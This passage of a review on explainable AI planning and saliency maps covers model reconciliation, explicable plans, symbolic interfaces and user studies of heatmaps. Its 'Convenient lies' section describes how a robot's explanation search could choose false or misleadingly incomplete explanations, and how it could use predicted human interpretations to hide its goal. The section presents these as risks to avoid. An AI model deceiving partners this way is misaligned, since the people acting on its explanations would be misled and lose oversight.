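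A minimally monotonic explanation can leave out items that a minimally complete one includes. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. To someone who knows none of this, tucking in the arm seems like a wasted step, and "moving requires a tucked arm" is a complete explanation. But if that person later learns that moving also requires a crouch, they will wonder why the plan has no separate crouching step. The minimally monotonic explanation consists instead of two other facts, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking in the arm produces one.

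The extra security takes longer to compute. In the four blocks problems, the monotonic search ran for 5 to 18 minutes, while the search for a complete explanation took about two minutes at most. The extra time is probably worthwhile when the partner will keep hearing news from other people, as a commander would, but a person who will watch the robot once and leave has little need for the added security.

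### Behaving as the partner expects

The robot can also avoid having to explain by choosing a plan close to what the human would expect, which planning researchers call an *explicable* plan. In the rescue case, the robot could clear the rubble and take A. The commander would see it on the route she expected, but the injured person would wait 18 minutes instead of 14. The commander's map would also stay wrong, and she might send a crew to the locked door on C.

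Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let a planner weigh the two approaches against each other. It considers pairs of a plan π and an explanation E, where the plan must be one the robot can carry out and must be the best one in the human's corrected model. From these it chooses the pair with the lowest value of

|E| + α × (C(π, R) − C*(R))

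The first term is the number of corrections. The second is the plan's extra cost in the robot's own model, multiplied by a weight α that the designer sets. If a plan in the rescue case is just a choice of route, and its cost includes any clearing, then A scores 0 + 4α and B scores 2 + 0. The scores are equal when α = 0.5. Below that, the robot takes A and sends nothing; above it, the robot takes B and sends both corrections.

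Even an expected route may need some explanation. In the researchers' demonstration, the route the commander expected was no longer passable. With a low α, the robot cleared a passage to follow a fairly similar route and reported one change to the map. With a higher α, it took its optimal route and reported three changes.

They also measured the trade-off in a mock rescue task with 27 people. On average, the robot's best plan had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, a compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one, and the plan people would expect had a cost of 16 and needed none. But people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already the best one on their own map. The researchers thought this was partly because the scoring system rewarded caution and partly because people can't always tell which plan is best.

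The formula counts only the robot's costs and, as Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out the effort a person spends understanding a correction or making sense of an odd plan. The best value of α must also depend on the job. Saving an injured person four minutes matters more than sparing a commander two short messages, but if a hospital robot's usual corridor is only ten seconds slower, the robot should probably take it.

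A robot can also choose a plan that makes its intentions easy to infer, which Sreedharan and colleagues call *legibility*. In their example, a robot must fetch one of two medical kits and treat a victim, and the observer has only a noisy sensor that reports how many steps the robot has taken. There are many paths to one kit and only two to the other. The robot fetches the kit with two paths because the observer can then guess most of its movements.

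### Answering "why not?"

A complete explanation, as defined, answers "Why this plan?" and so covers every alternative. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, the answer to a contrastive question, "Why not that plan?", only has to make the robot's plan come out better than the one the person named. If the commander asks "Why not A?", the robot can answer "A is blocked", which is enough because she now expects A to take 18 minutes and B to take 14. She still expects C to take 12, so she may go on to ask "Why not C?" and hear about the locked door.

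This takes two exchanges where the complete explanation takes one. It works best when the person has only a few alternatives in mind. A commander who has never considered C doesn't need to hear about it. Sreedharan and colleagues note that explicit questions also help when people know all the facts but still fail to work out the best plan. If the commander names her alternative, the program can trace both plans step by step and show her where hers goes wrong.

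*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes another way to answer such questions. The planner turns the question into an extra constraint on its problem and plans again. "Why not A?" becomes "find the best plan that uses A", and the planner can report that this plan would take 18 minutes. This method has the advantage of not requiring a guess about the commander's beliefs. But if she thinks A takes 10 minutes, the answer may puzzle her, and she would still need to be told about the rubble.

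The same idea works for agents that keep explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) treats a contrastive question as a filter. The program starts from everything that explains why the agent did X and keeps only what explains why it did X rather than some alternative F. If the question doesn't state F, the program also needs a rule for deciding which alternatives could count as F.

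### Explaining over time, and to several people

The robot doesn't have to send both corrections at the start. As it passes the turning for A, it could report that A is blocked, and as it passes the turning for C, it could report that C is locked. Each message would then arrive just as the commander begins to wonder why the robot didn't turn. If it sent "C is locked" first, she would see no point in the message, because she would still be expecting the robot to take A. The risk of splitting the explanation is that between the two messages she expects the robot to take C, and she might send someone there to meet it.

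*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* describes a slower version of this. A new software update lets a robot perform complex manoeuvres, but using them all on the first day might alarm its user. The robot could instead explain a few of them and otherwise behave as before, gradually updating the user's model.

Partners can also be wrong about different things. Suppose a medic inside the building knows that A is blocked but thinks that B has collapsed and C is open. The commander needs to hear about A and C, while the medic needs to hear about B and C. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that if the robot produces a separate explanation for each person, the explanations may be inconsistent, which could confuse a team that relies on a shared mental model. Their program looks for one explanation that works for everyone. Here it would be "A is blocked, C is locked and B is open", so each person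 hears one thing they already knew.

A partner's model may also be less detailed than the agent's. If the commander's map shows no doors, "the door on C is locked" refers to something her model doesn't contain. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a method that uses the alternatives a person proposes to estimate how detailed their model is, then adds only the details that rule those alternatives out.

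### The partner's model is a guess

The most obvious objection is that the agent has no access to H. The 2017 paper assumed that someone had supplied the human's model, in the same format as the robot's, so that it could concentrate on the search.

Chakraborti and colleagues' first reply was to plan for several possible models. Suppose the robot is sure the commander doesn't know about the rubble, and gives a probability of 0.7 that she thinks C is open. Then "A is blocked" will work only if she already knows the door is locked, which has a probability of 0.3, while "A is blocked and C is locked" will work either way. The researchers call an explanation that works in every possible model *conformant*. In one demonstration, the robot was unsure about four items, which gave sixteen possible models. Three corrections covered them all, but the commander already knew one. They concede that redundant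 messages like this can annoy people and reduce their trust.

The robot could ask its partner a question first, and explain only if the answer shows that an explanation is needed. This saves little when the items are simple facts, because a question such as "Do you know that C is locked?" already tells the partner that C is locked. Asking makes more sense when one answer could make several corrections unnecessary.

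Neither method helps with errors that the robot has no reason to suspect. If the commander thinks the robot is looking for gas leaks rather than people, and the robot's list of possible models doesn't include that belief, no correction based on the list will satisfy her. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* suggests that the robot treat a failed explanation as a sign that it has misjudged the person, and then ask for more information.

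The robot's model may also be wrong. For example, the commander may know that a caretaker has just unlocked C. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue in which a language model helps each side find out what the other is missing. It drops the earlier assumption that one side starts with a correct model. Moorman and colleagues plan to measure how far each model is from the truth and from the other model as the dialogue goes on. But their planned tests only cover cases where both models are correct but incomplete, so the two sides would never contradict each other about the door.

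Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) come closer to a working system in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. Their robot is a wheelchair with a mechanical arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks a question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", the system works out the one belief that the question reveals, rather than estimating the user's whole model. A language model checks in turn whether the robot has any record of such an object, whether it can already do what the user asks, whether it has located the object in the room, and whether some unmet condition is blocking the action. The system bases its explanation on the first check that accounts for the problem. The user can then object, for example with "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the system corrects the robot's record.

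Besch and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 40 recorded situations, with three runs of each. All the explanations about objects the robot had not located were correct, as were 79% of those about unmet conditions. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed as "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy to 92%. The same language model did considerably worse when it had the camera image but not the robot's records, so the system was not just making plausible guesses.

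One of the researchers graded the answers, together with the same language model that had produced them, and no users took part. The system also defers to the user. If it checks the camera image again and still can't find the object, it adds the object to the robot's record anyway and asks the user to steer the arm towards it. That suits a person who can see the cup, but it would suit the rescue commander less well, because her map is the one that is out of date.

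In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models can work out what a person has left unsaid. In their opening example, a user asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent and expects it to charge a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. They generated 500 planning problems in five domains and gave the language models the robot's model, the human's model, and the plan the human expected. The language models had to name the human's goals, including those the robot didn't have.

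The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden goals in problems about planetary rovers and named exactly the right set in 56% of the problems. In problems about satellites, it found 55% of the hidden goals and named exactly the right set in 15% of the problems. When the researchers slightly changed the wording of the prompt, the share it got exactly right fell from 15% to 7%. None of the models asked a question without being told to. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, with another language model playing the human, and this greatly improved the results in some domains.

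These were medium-sized open models, and stronger ones may well do better. But the researchers also gave them the human's model, which a real agent would have to guess. Asking the user about it seems more promising than inferring it silently. Besch and colleagues' system also depends on what the user says, and it has to identify only one mistaken belief at a time.

### Agents without a planning model

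Model reconciliation needs a list of facts and actions that can differ between two models. The hospital robot's neural network and a language-model agent may have no such list. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), both the original method and the later one for unknown human models consider only optimal plans in classical planning, in which the result of each action is certain and the planner knows the starting situation.

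The 2020 survey replies that reconciliation doesn't depend on how the models are written. This is true of the definition, but the search still has to try out corrections one by one, and the commander couldn't have beliefs about a network's weights. The same problem recurs in *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), which describes an agent that reasons about what an observer believes and discusses model reconciliation in its account of explanation. For an agent with a learned policy, however, it uses standard saliency methods that perturb the network's input, "despite the current shortcomings". Kambhampati and colleagues' proposal for a shared set of symbols is meant to address this problem.

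Besch and colleagues' system leaves this question open because its language model reads records that engineers had already organised as named objects, actions and conditions. For a policy without such records, someone would have to produce a symbolic description and check that it matches what the policy does. If it doesn't match, the search will still return corrections, but they will have little to do with why the robot turned.

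### Convenient lies

The definition requires every correction to agree with R, the agent's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out at the end of their 2017 paper that if a designer drops this requirement, the same program can produce explanations that are false according to that model.

In the rescue case, the shortest true explanation has two corrections. But if the robot falsely tells the commander that B takes 9 minutes, B appears faster than both A (10 minutes) and C (12 minutes), and one correction is enough. A program that looks for the shortest explanation without having to keep to R would therefore choose the lie. The better the robot's estimate of her beliefs, the more reliably it could find a lie that she would accept. Acting in line with expectations carries a similar risk, because a robot that can predict how people will interpret its behaviour can also use those predictions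 to hide its goal.

People don't object to all such lies. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* mentions a study in which participants were generally positive about lying for the greater good, especially when their teammate wouldn't find out. They were much less willing to lie if they would be caught, unless the teammate was a robot. This is weak support for letting robots lie, because the study measured how people feel about telling lies, while the commander has to act on what she is told.

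The requirement to agree with R rules out false statements but not misleading omissions. Chakraborti and colleagues say that an agent that uses gaps in someone's knowledge to keep an explanation short could count as lying by omission. In the rescue case, the robot doesn't mention its low battery because the battery level doesn't affect the choice of route. If the commander then sends the robot on to a second casualty, it may run out of power on the way.

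## Theory: what a highlighted input leaves out

The hospital robot's screen could show the nurse its camera picture with the most influential patches coloured in. A program can make such a map for any learned policy, including one with no list of facts to compare with the nurse's. Baier, Keane and colleagues give the current form of the argument against relying on such maps in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview for the AAAI conference of 2026. They write that feature attribution may reveal which features influenced an action, but it doesn't clarify how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. They add that this won't surprise researchers in the area, and they don't prove it. Designers can address some of these problems more easily than others.

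### What the agent does with the information

An attribution shows where a model is sensitive. It doesn't show what the model does there. Suppose a robot is driving down a wide corridor and a nurse is standing on the left. One version of the robot brings medicines to anyone who is waiting, so it steers towards her. Another version keeps away from people. Let n be 1 if there is a nurse on the left and 0 if there isn't, and let each policy produce a number for "steer left":

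- Approaching robot: f = 0.5 + 0.4n
- Avoiding robot: f = 0.5 − 0.4n

With the nurse in view, the first robot's output is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. When an engineer covers the nurse in the picture, both outputs become 0.5. The nurse's score is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for the first robot and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for the second. But many maps show only the size of the change. A popular method for game-playing agents, by Greydanus and colleagues, squares the change, which removes the sign. On such a map, the nurse is equally bright for both robots, although one is coming to meet her and the other is avoiding her.

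With a signed map, which shows positive scores in red and negative ones in blue, a viewer could tell these two robots apart if they knew the scores were for "steer left". The signs wouldn't help in most other cases. For example, a robot might turn back when it sees a patient's bed, with the bed scoring +0.6 for "turn back". The robot may have learned to turn back from anything wide, or only from patients. A nurse about to leave a linen trolley in the corridor needs to know which, but the bed's score would be +0.6 either way.

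### Space-time tubes

Kambhampati calls the result of highlighting a whole course of action "space-time tubes." A highlight in a single picture is a flat region. If the pictures from a journey are stacked in order, the highlighted regions form a tube through the stack, and the viewer has to work out from its shape what the agent was doing.

The nurse would have a lot to look at. A robot that takes ten pictures a second on a four-minute delivery takes 2,400 pictures, and a ten-by-ten grid on each gives 240,000 scores. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that communicating only through such raw signals puts an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people, and suggest that this may be why humans evolved symbolic language. They offer no measurements, and a designer could show the nurse only a handful of important moments, so the amount of material is probably not the decisive objection.

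More importantly, each saliency map covers only one decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reviews ways to explain agents that learn by trial and error, accordingly lists saliency maps among its "action-level" methods. A map of the present decision can provably leave out the agent's plan entirely.

Imagine two robots leaving the pharmacy along a corridor divided into squares, with a junction at square 3. Both are now at square 1. At the junction, the ward robot will turn left to ward 4, where the nurse is waiting, and the charger robot will turn right to its charging bay. Before the junction, both policies compute the same number for "drive forward",

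f = 0.8 − 0.6c + 0.1b,

where c is 1 if something is in the way and b is the battery charge as a fraction. The way is clear and the battery is full, so f = 0.9. The engineer now replaces one input at a time:

| | Ward robot | Charger robot |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the clear path (replaced by an obstacle) | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Score for the battery (replaced by an empty one) | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Score for the position (replaced by square 0) | 0 | 0 |
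| Action at square 1 | forward | forward |
| Action at square 2 | forward | forward |
| Action at square 3 | left, to the ward | right, to the charger |

The two maps are identical because a perturbation score is the difference between the policy's output for the present input and its output for an altered input that the engineer tries. Any two policies that agree on all of these inputs get the same scores, even if they differ on others. Gradient methods depend on even less, because the outputs immediately around the present input determine the gradient.

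Trying more distant inputs doesn't always help. If the engineer replaces the position with square 3, "drive forward" drops to 0 for both robots, since neither drives straight on at the junction. The position then scores +0.90 on both maps. From this she can infer that something happens at the junction, but not which way either robot will turn.

Many learned agents have a second network that estimates future reward, and an engineer can partly get around this problem by making a saliency map for that estimate instead of for the action. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) did this in *Bridging the Gap* when they needed saliency maps for a puzzle game. If the ward is worth more to the agent than the charger, the two maps may differ. But the nurse still couldn't tell from a difference in expected reward where the robot was going.

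The maps of the actions will also differ once the robots reach the junction, but by then the nurse can see which way his robot is turning.

Maps can also differ in ways that don't matter to the partner. Suppose one robot detects obstacles with its camera and another with a laser, and the two sensors always agree. Both robots drive in exactly the same way, but covering the camera affects only the first. An engineer would want to know this, because a smeared lens will stop only that robot from working properly, but the nurse sees no difference between the two.

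### The machine's units and the partner's words

Attributions score the machine's own inputs, so when a region near the floor is highlighted, the nurse has to decide whether it represents a bed, a wheel, a shadow or a wet patch. People often do this easily, but a highlighted region can contain the right object without showing the fact about it that matters. In the puzzle game that Sreedharan and colleagues used, the player can push a box only after turning on a switch. Every saliency map they showed included the switch, but none could show that it had to be on.

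Conditions about absence are even harder to highlight. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a character climbs ladders and jumps over a skull to reach a key. The character can walk left only when the skull isn't there. When that condition holds, a map can only mark an empty piece of floor.

A map also doesn't show a goal, a next step or an alternative. Designers could add a kind of alternative by scoring the difference between two outputs, such as "turn round" minus "drive on". This would show which inputs favour one action over the other at that moment. But the nurse's alternative is usually a whole route, which may begin with the same action as the robot's chosen route.

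Baier and colleagues point to older planning methods that handled this part better. A *causal link* records that one action in a plan produces something a later action needs. If the robot stops at the supply room, the link might be that it fetches the key card it needs to open ward 4. A saliency map of the same moment would probably highlight the supply room door. Like Miller, Baier and colleagues think explanations may have to refer to an agent's intent and beliefs, and they add its capabilities.

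### A symbolic interface

Kambhampati and colleagues call their proposed layer of shared symbols a *symbolic interface*. They want it to use people's own concepts because the abstractions a learning system forms for its own efficiency are unlikely to match ours. The interface would also let a person give advice, such as "keep out of this corridor during ward rounds".

Sreedharan and colleagues built a working version for questions of the form "why not do this instead?". They first collected concepts by having graduate students play two variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and then describe what they thought mattered for particular actions. Six students produced 25 distinct concepts for one variant, and seven produced 38 for the other. The researchers dropped a few descriptions they couldn't understand.

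They then trained a detector for each concept, a small classifier that predicts from a state of the game whether the concept is present, such as whether the switch is on. They wrote scripts to find positive and negative examples, and the detectors averaged more than 99% accuracy.

The third stage fits a small part of a symbolic model. The agent first runs the user's alternative in its own model of the task to see whether it fails or merely costs more. If an action fails, the program looks for a missing condition by elimination. Suppose the nurse asks the hospital robot why it didn't use the east door, and in its model the robot can't get through. Three concepts from his vocabulary are absent at that moment, so each might be the missing condition. The program samples similar situations in which the robot does get through, and strikes out any concept that was absent in one of them:

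| Situation in which the robot gets through | Door unlocked | Lights on | Lift free | Conditions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sampled yet | | | | all three |
| Sample 1 | yes | yes | no | door unlocked, lights on |
| Sample 2 | yes | no | yes | door unlocked |

The robot can now answer that the door is locked. If the alternative would work but costs too much, the program looks for concepts that set a minimum cost. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers added an attack action, and one answer was that attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500, compared with 20 for the agent's own plan.

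The elimination also shows when the vocabulary is too small. If nobody had listed "door unlocked", the second sample would have eliminated the last remaining concept. An empty list means no single concept in the vocabulary can explain the failure, and the program reports this.

This check can miss a gap in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary contains "daytime" but not "door unlocked", and a porter unlocks the door every morning and locks it every evening. "Daytime" is then true in every sample where the robot gets through, so it passes the check, and the robot tells the nurse that it can't use the door at night. The nurse might then wait until morning instead of fetching a key. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a system interpreting people's advice may make a similar mistake by settling for an explanation in words it already has.

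To guard against weak evidence, Sreedharan and colleagues attach a probability to each answer. Suppose a concept holds in a fraction p of all sampled situations, and the program begins by giving it an even chance of being a necessary condition. If the action succeeds once with the concept present, and the detector is perfect, the probability becomes

1 / (1 + p).

For a rare concept with p = 0.2 this is 0.83, but for a common one with p = 0.95 it is only 0.51, because the concept would probably have been there anyway. This happened in one of the Montezuma tests, where the program eliminated all the wrong answers but still gave the right one a probability of about 0.5. If a designer set a strict threshold, the program would not give the right answer even though it had found it.

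The program found the correct condition or cost in every test, but these were small games, and for Montezuma's Revenge the researchers had written the list of concepts themselves. Of 20 students shown two explanations of why an alternative failed, 19 preferred the one that named the missing condition to the one that only identified the failed action. For explanations about cost, the main results give 16 out of 20 and an appendix gives 14. The students rated the explanations they chose at 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5 for completeness, so they still wanted to know more. In a separate comparison with saliency maps, people who received the conditions finished the game faster.

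A more serious worry is that the explanation may not be faithful to how the agent decides. The program learns how the task works according to the agent's model and assumes that the agent chooses sensibly given that model. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might not follow its own model, and people could then trust the explanation more than they should. For example, the robot might truthfully tell the nurse that the east door is locked, although its policy would have avoided the door anyway because of glare from a window, which a saliency map might have shown.

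Having one user supply every concept for the interface would also be tiring, so the researchers suggest shared databases for each field and ready-made object recognisers for everyday things such as beds and doors. That seems realistic for a hospital corridor, but it would be harder for a specialised job where people disagree about what the words mean.

### When the agent has concepts that people lack

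So far the missing word has been one that someone could supply, but an agent better than any human at its task may rely on distinctions that nobody has named.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from its network. This is encouraging for a symbolic interface, because it suggests that an agent can arrive at human concepts without being taught them.

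The match may be only partial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its better play. The deeper layers might still hold the concepts in a form that the tests missed.

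Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and then teach them to people. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, and looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

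Four grandmasters then took part. They solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved a new set of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth solved just one more puzzle than before. All four followed the same procedure, so practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the gain. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the result as showing that such teaching is possible at the highest human level, which is fair if "possible" means only that it can happen.

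The grandmasters learned the concept from examples of play, without needing a definition or highlighted squares. Kambhampati and colleagues had already suggested that agents that know more than their users could borrow from tutoring software. But such teaching requires a motivated expert with time to study, so it would suit someone who will work with the same agent for years, but not a nurse in the middle of a shift.

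In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) go further and propose coining new words that people and machines share. In their view, a useful new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. They demonstrated the idea by teaching a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers. In that example, people taught the machine a word for a concept they already had. It is much harder to coin a word for something that only the machine can recognise, although Schut and colleagues' results suggest that experts could learn some of these words.

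### In defence of highlighting

A saliency map needs no concept list, detectors or survey of users. An engineer can make one for almost any policy that takes pictures as input, which is probably one reason there are so many. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 32 works on them, most of which used Atari 2600 games. A map also comes from the policy itself, whereas the symbolic method uses the agent's model of the task.

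The objection about units doesn't apply when the inputs already have names. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), an agent guides an aircraft around a no-fly zone, and its inputs include the aircraft's coordinates and the target. The researchers followed the scores through a whole flight. With only a few named inputs, the "tube" becomes a few lines on a chart that a person can read. Early on, the agent's sensitivity was balanced between safety and the target. Later the target's score rose steadily, which they interpreted as a shift from avoiding danger to completing the task.

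This is the most promising answer to the objection about time, but the researchers were interpreting their own agent and already knew its goal. They didn't test whether an air traffic controller would see the same thing in the chart, or see it soon enough to use it.

Defenders can also compare saliency maps to gaze. People often guess what someone will do next from where that person is looking, and they might predict an agent's actions from its highlighted regions in the same way. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier study of agents learning to play Atari games. During training, the agents' saliency maps gradually became more like records of where human players look, and the agents played better as the similarity increased.

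That is evidence that the maps resemble gaze, but not that people can read intentions from them. Gaze is useful partly because people tend to look at things before acting on them. A saliency score measures how strongly the present output depends on a region, and in the example of the two robots the score was the same for different destinations. If the nurse reads a highlighted bed as he would a colleague's glance, he may expect the robot to go round the bed when it has learned to stop.

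The best argument for highlighting is that it can point to something nobody has named yet. Kambhampati and colleagues and Sreedharan and colleagues favor a symbolic interface, but both suggest that when the vocabulary is too small, the system could use a saliency map to help the person find the missing concept. Suppose the hospital robot turns back from a corridor and no concept on its list explains why. The screen marks a patch of floor, and the nurse checks it and finds it wet. Someone can then train a detector for "wet floor". Before giving wet floors as the reason, the program can test whether the robot does turn back from them.

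## Experiments with highlighted images

Most experiments on highlighting have used still photographs and a classifier that labels them. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 such studies from 52 publications. She included only studies that measured how well people did a task with saliency maps, not those that just asked whether people liked or trusted the maps. Her search ended in February 2024, and she expected the collection to be out of date within months or years.

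### Tasks about the AI and tasks about the image

Müller divides the studies by what the person has to think about. In an AI-focused task, people try to learn something about the AI, such as which label it will choose or whether it relies on a cue it should ignore. In an image-focused task, they use the AI's help to decide something about the picture, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Finding a cue the AI should ignore is much like debugging, and classifying a picture with the AI's help is closer to collaboration. These categories match only roughly, because people who collaborate with an AI also need to predict what it will do, and Müller counts prediction as AI-focused.

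Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with a condition without explanations. Of these, 26 (55.3%) found some benefit, 33 (70.2%) found no detectable difference in at least one condition, and 14 (29.8%) found some negative effect. The counts add up to more than 47 because the same study can find a benefit in one condition and a negative effect in another.

Müller warns against reading too much into these figures. If maps helped people overall but hurt them in a single condition, the study counts equally as showing a benefit and a harm, regardless of the size of each effect. She also didn't exclude weak studies, and only about half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Still, the figures make it hard to claim that saliency maps help people in general.

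In 25 studies, researchers compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or with other types of explanation, such as similar pictures from the training data. The ordinary maps did worse in 76% of these studies. But Müller points out that researchers who invent a new method often design the study to show its strengths. The ordinary maps might therefore do better in a neutral comparison.

Highlights helped less often in image-focused tasks, and usually only when the AI's prediction was correct. In AI-focused tasks, they usually helped when the prediction was incorrect. This makes sense, because someone looking for an AI's errors can learn a lot from a highlight in the wrong place but has little to find when the AI is right. Someone classifying a picture can see where to look from the highlight for a correct prediction, but may be misled by the highlight for an incorrect one. In a study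 of doctors that Müller describes, maps improved diagnosis only when the disease was present, and otherwise led doctors to diagnose diseases that the patients didn't have.

This is bad news for a partner, who most needs help when the AI is wrong.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people photographs with the label a classifier had chosen and its confidence in that label. Each person judged whether the labels on 30 test photographs were right. About half the people worked with ImageNet, a large collection that includes many everyday objects, and the rest with photographs of 120 breeds of dog.

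Some people saw only the photograph, the label and the confidence score. Others also saw a heatmap, which is a saliency map in colour, or three similar training photographs with the same label. For one group, the heatmap came from a program that marks whatever object stands out in a picture, without using the classifier.

| What people saw besides the photograph and label | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
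|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients, was by far the most common method in Müller's review. Extremal Perturbation searches for the part of the picture that best supports the label. On ImageNet, people who saw heatmaps from either method did not do significantly better than those who saw the heatmap that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or similar photographs did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score.

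The classifier was wrong on two thirds of these photographs, half of which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted any label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People with the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also had a heatmap were right up to 88.8% of the time. So heatmaps helped in this case, although Müller's review cites this study as evidence that they don't help with simple classification. But the heatmap that ignored the classifier helped too, so people may have benefited from seeing where the main object was, regardless of how the classifier had labeled it.

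On unaltered dog photographs, people did worse than the automatic rule whether or not they saw heatmaps, averaging 76.5% against its 81.1%. Most of them probably didn't know enough about dogs to correct the classifier. The researchers also used ImageNet to test 11 machine learning experts. The five shown Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0% and the six shown similar photographs averaged 76.7%, but these groups are too small to draw conclusions from.

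*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined what people can learn from an explanation when they have little other information. It included 19 studies with 50 people each, several of which used Grad-CAM heatmaps on photographs of birds. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its heatmap and said whether they believed the prediction. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

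In a harder task, people saw four heatmaps of the same bird, each explaining a different species, with the names hidden. They had to choose the heatmap for the correct species, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. When the researchers asked which species the classifier had chosen, people answered correctly 53.6% of the time even when the classifier was wrong. The heatmaps therefore gave people some idea of what the classifier had chosen, but very little help in noticing its mistakes, which a partner needs to notice when deciding whether to act on the label.

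Real users normally see the label, but the HIVE researchers hid it, so they could compare participants' results only with guessing, not with the results of people who had no heatmap. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* also argues against asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, because their answers vary so much.

That 2023 paper is mainly about another type of explanation that HIVE tested, which compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. The objection therefore matters less for heatmaps.

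People still wanted explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses or 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Predicting a classifier

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, people could study 12 similar ones and the classifier's results on them. Half the people also saw saliency maps of those 12. People with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely statistically significant and amounts to less than one extra correct answer over 14 photographs.

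Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test with 1,150 people. Participants first studied photographs together with the classifier's predictions, and some also saw saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for new photographs without any maps. A map could therefore help only if people learned something from it that they could use later, not just by looking convincing or giving away the answer.

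The experiment had three parts. In one, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and ignored the animal. In another, it distinguished two types of leaf that look alike to non-experts. The last part used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Photographs | Correct without maps, last session | Correct after studying maps, last session | Accuracy with maps divided by accuracy without, all sessions |
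|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 1.10 |
| ImageNet | 58.8% | 54.1% | 0.90 |

The gain for huskies and wolves is large. The snow and the animal are in different parts of the picture, so a highlight shows which of them the classifier uses. According to Müller, the ImageNet photographs included two similar species of fox. A saliency map that covers the fox can't show why the classifier chose one species over the other. She concludes that saliency maps help when people can work out from the highlighted area what the AI is using.

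This is the best evidence from still images that highlighting can help a partner. A nurse might learn from a few maps that a robot avoids reflections on the floor, and then predict its detours on sunny days without seeing more maps. It would be hard to tell in advance which maps will help in this way. Colin and colleagues found that none of the automatic measures of faithfulness they tried predicted which maps would be useful to people.

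### Looking for a hidden fault

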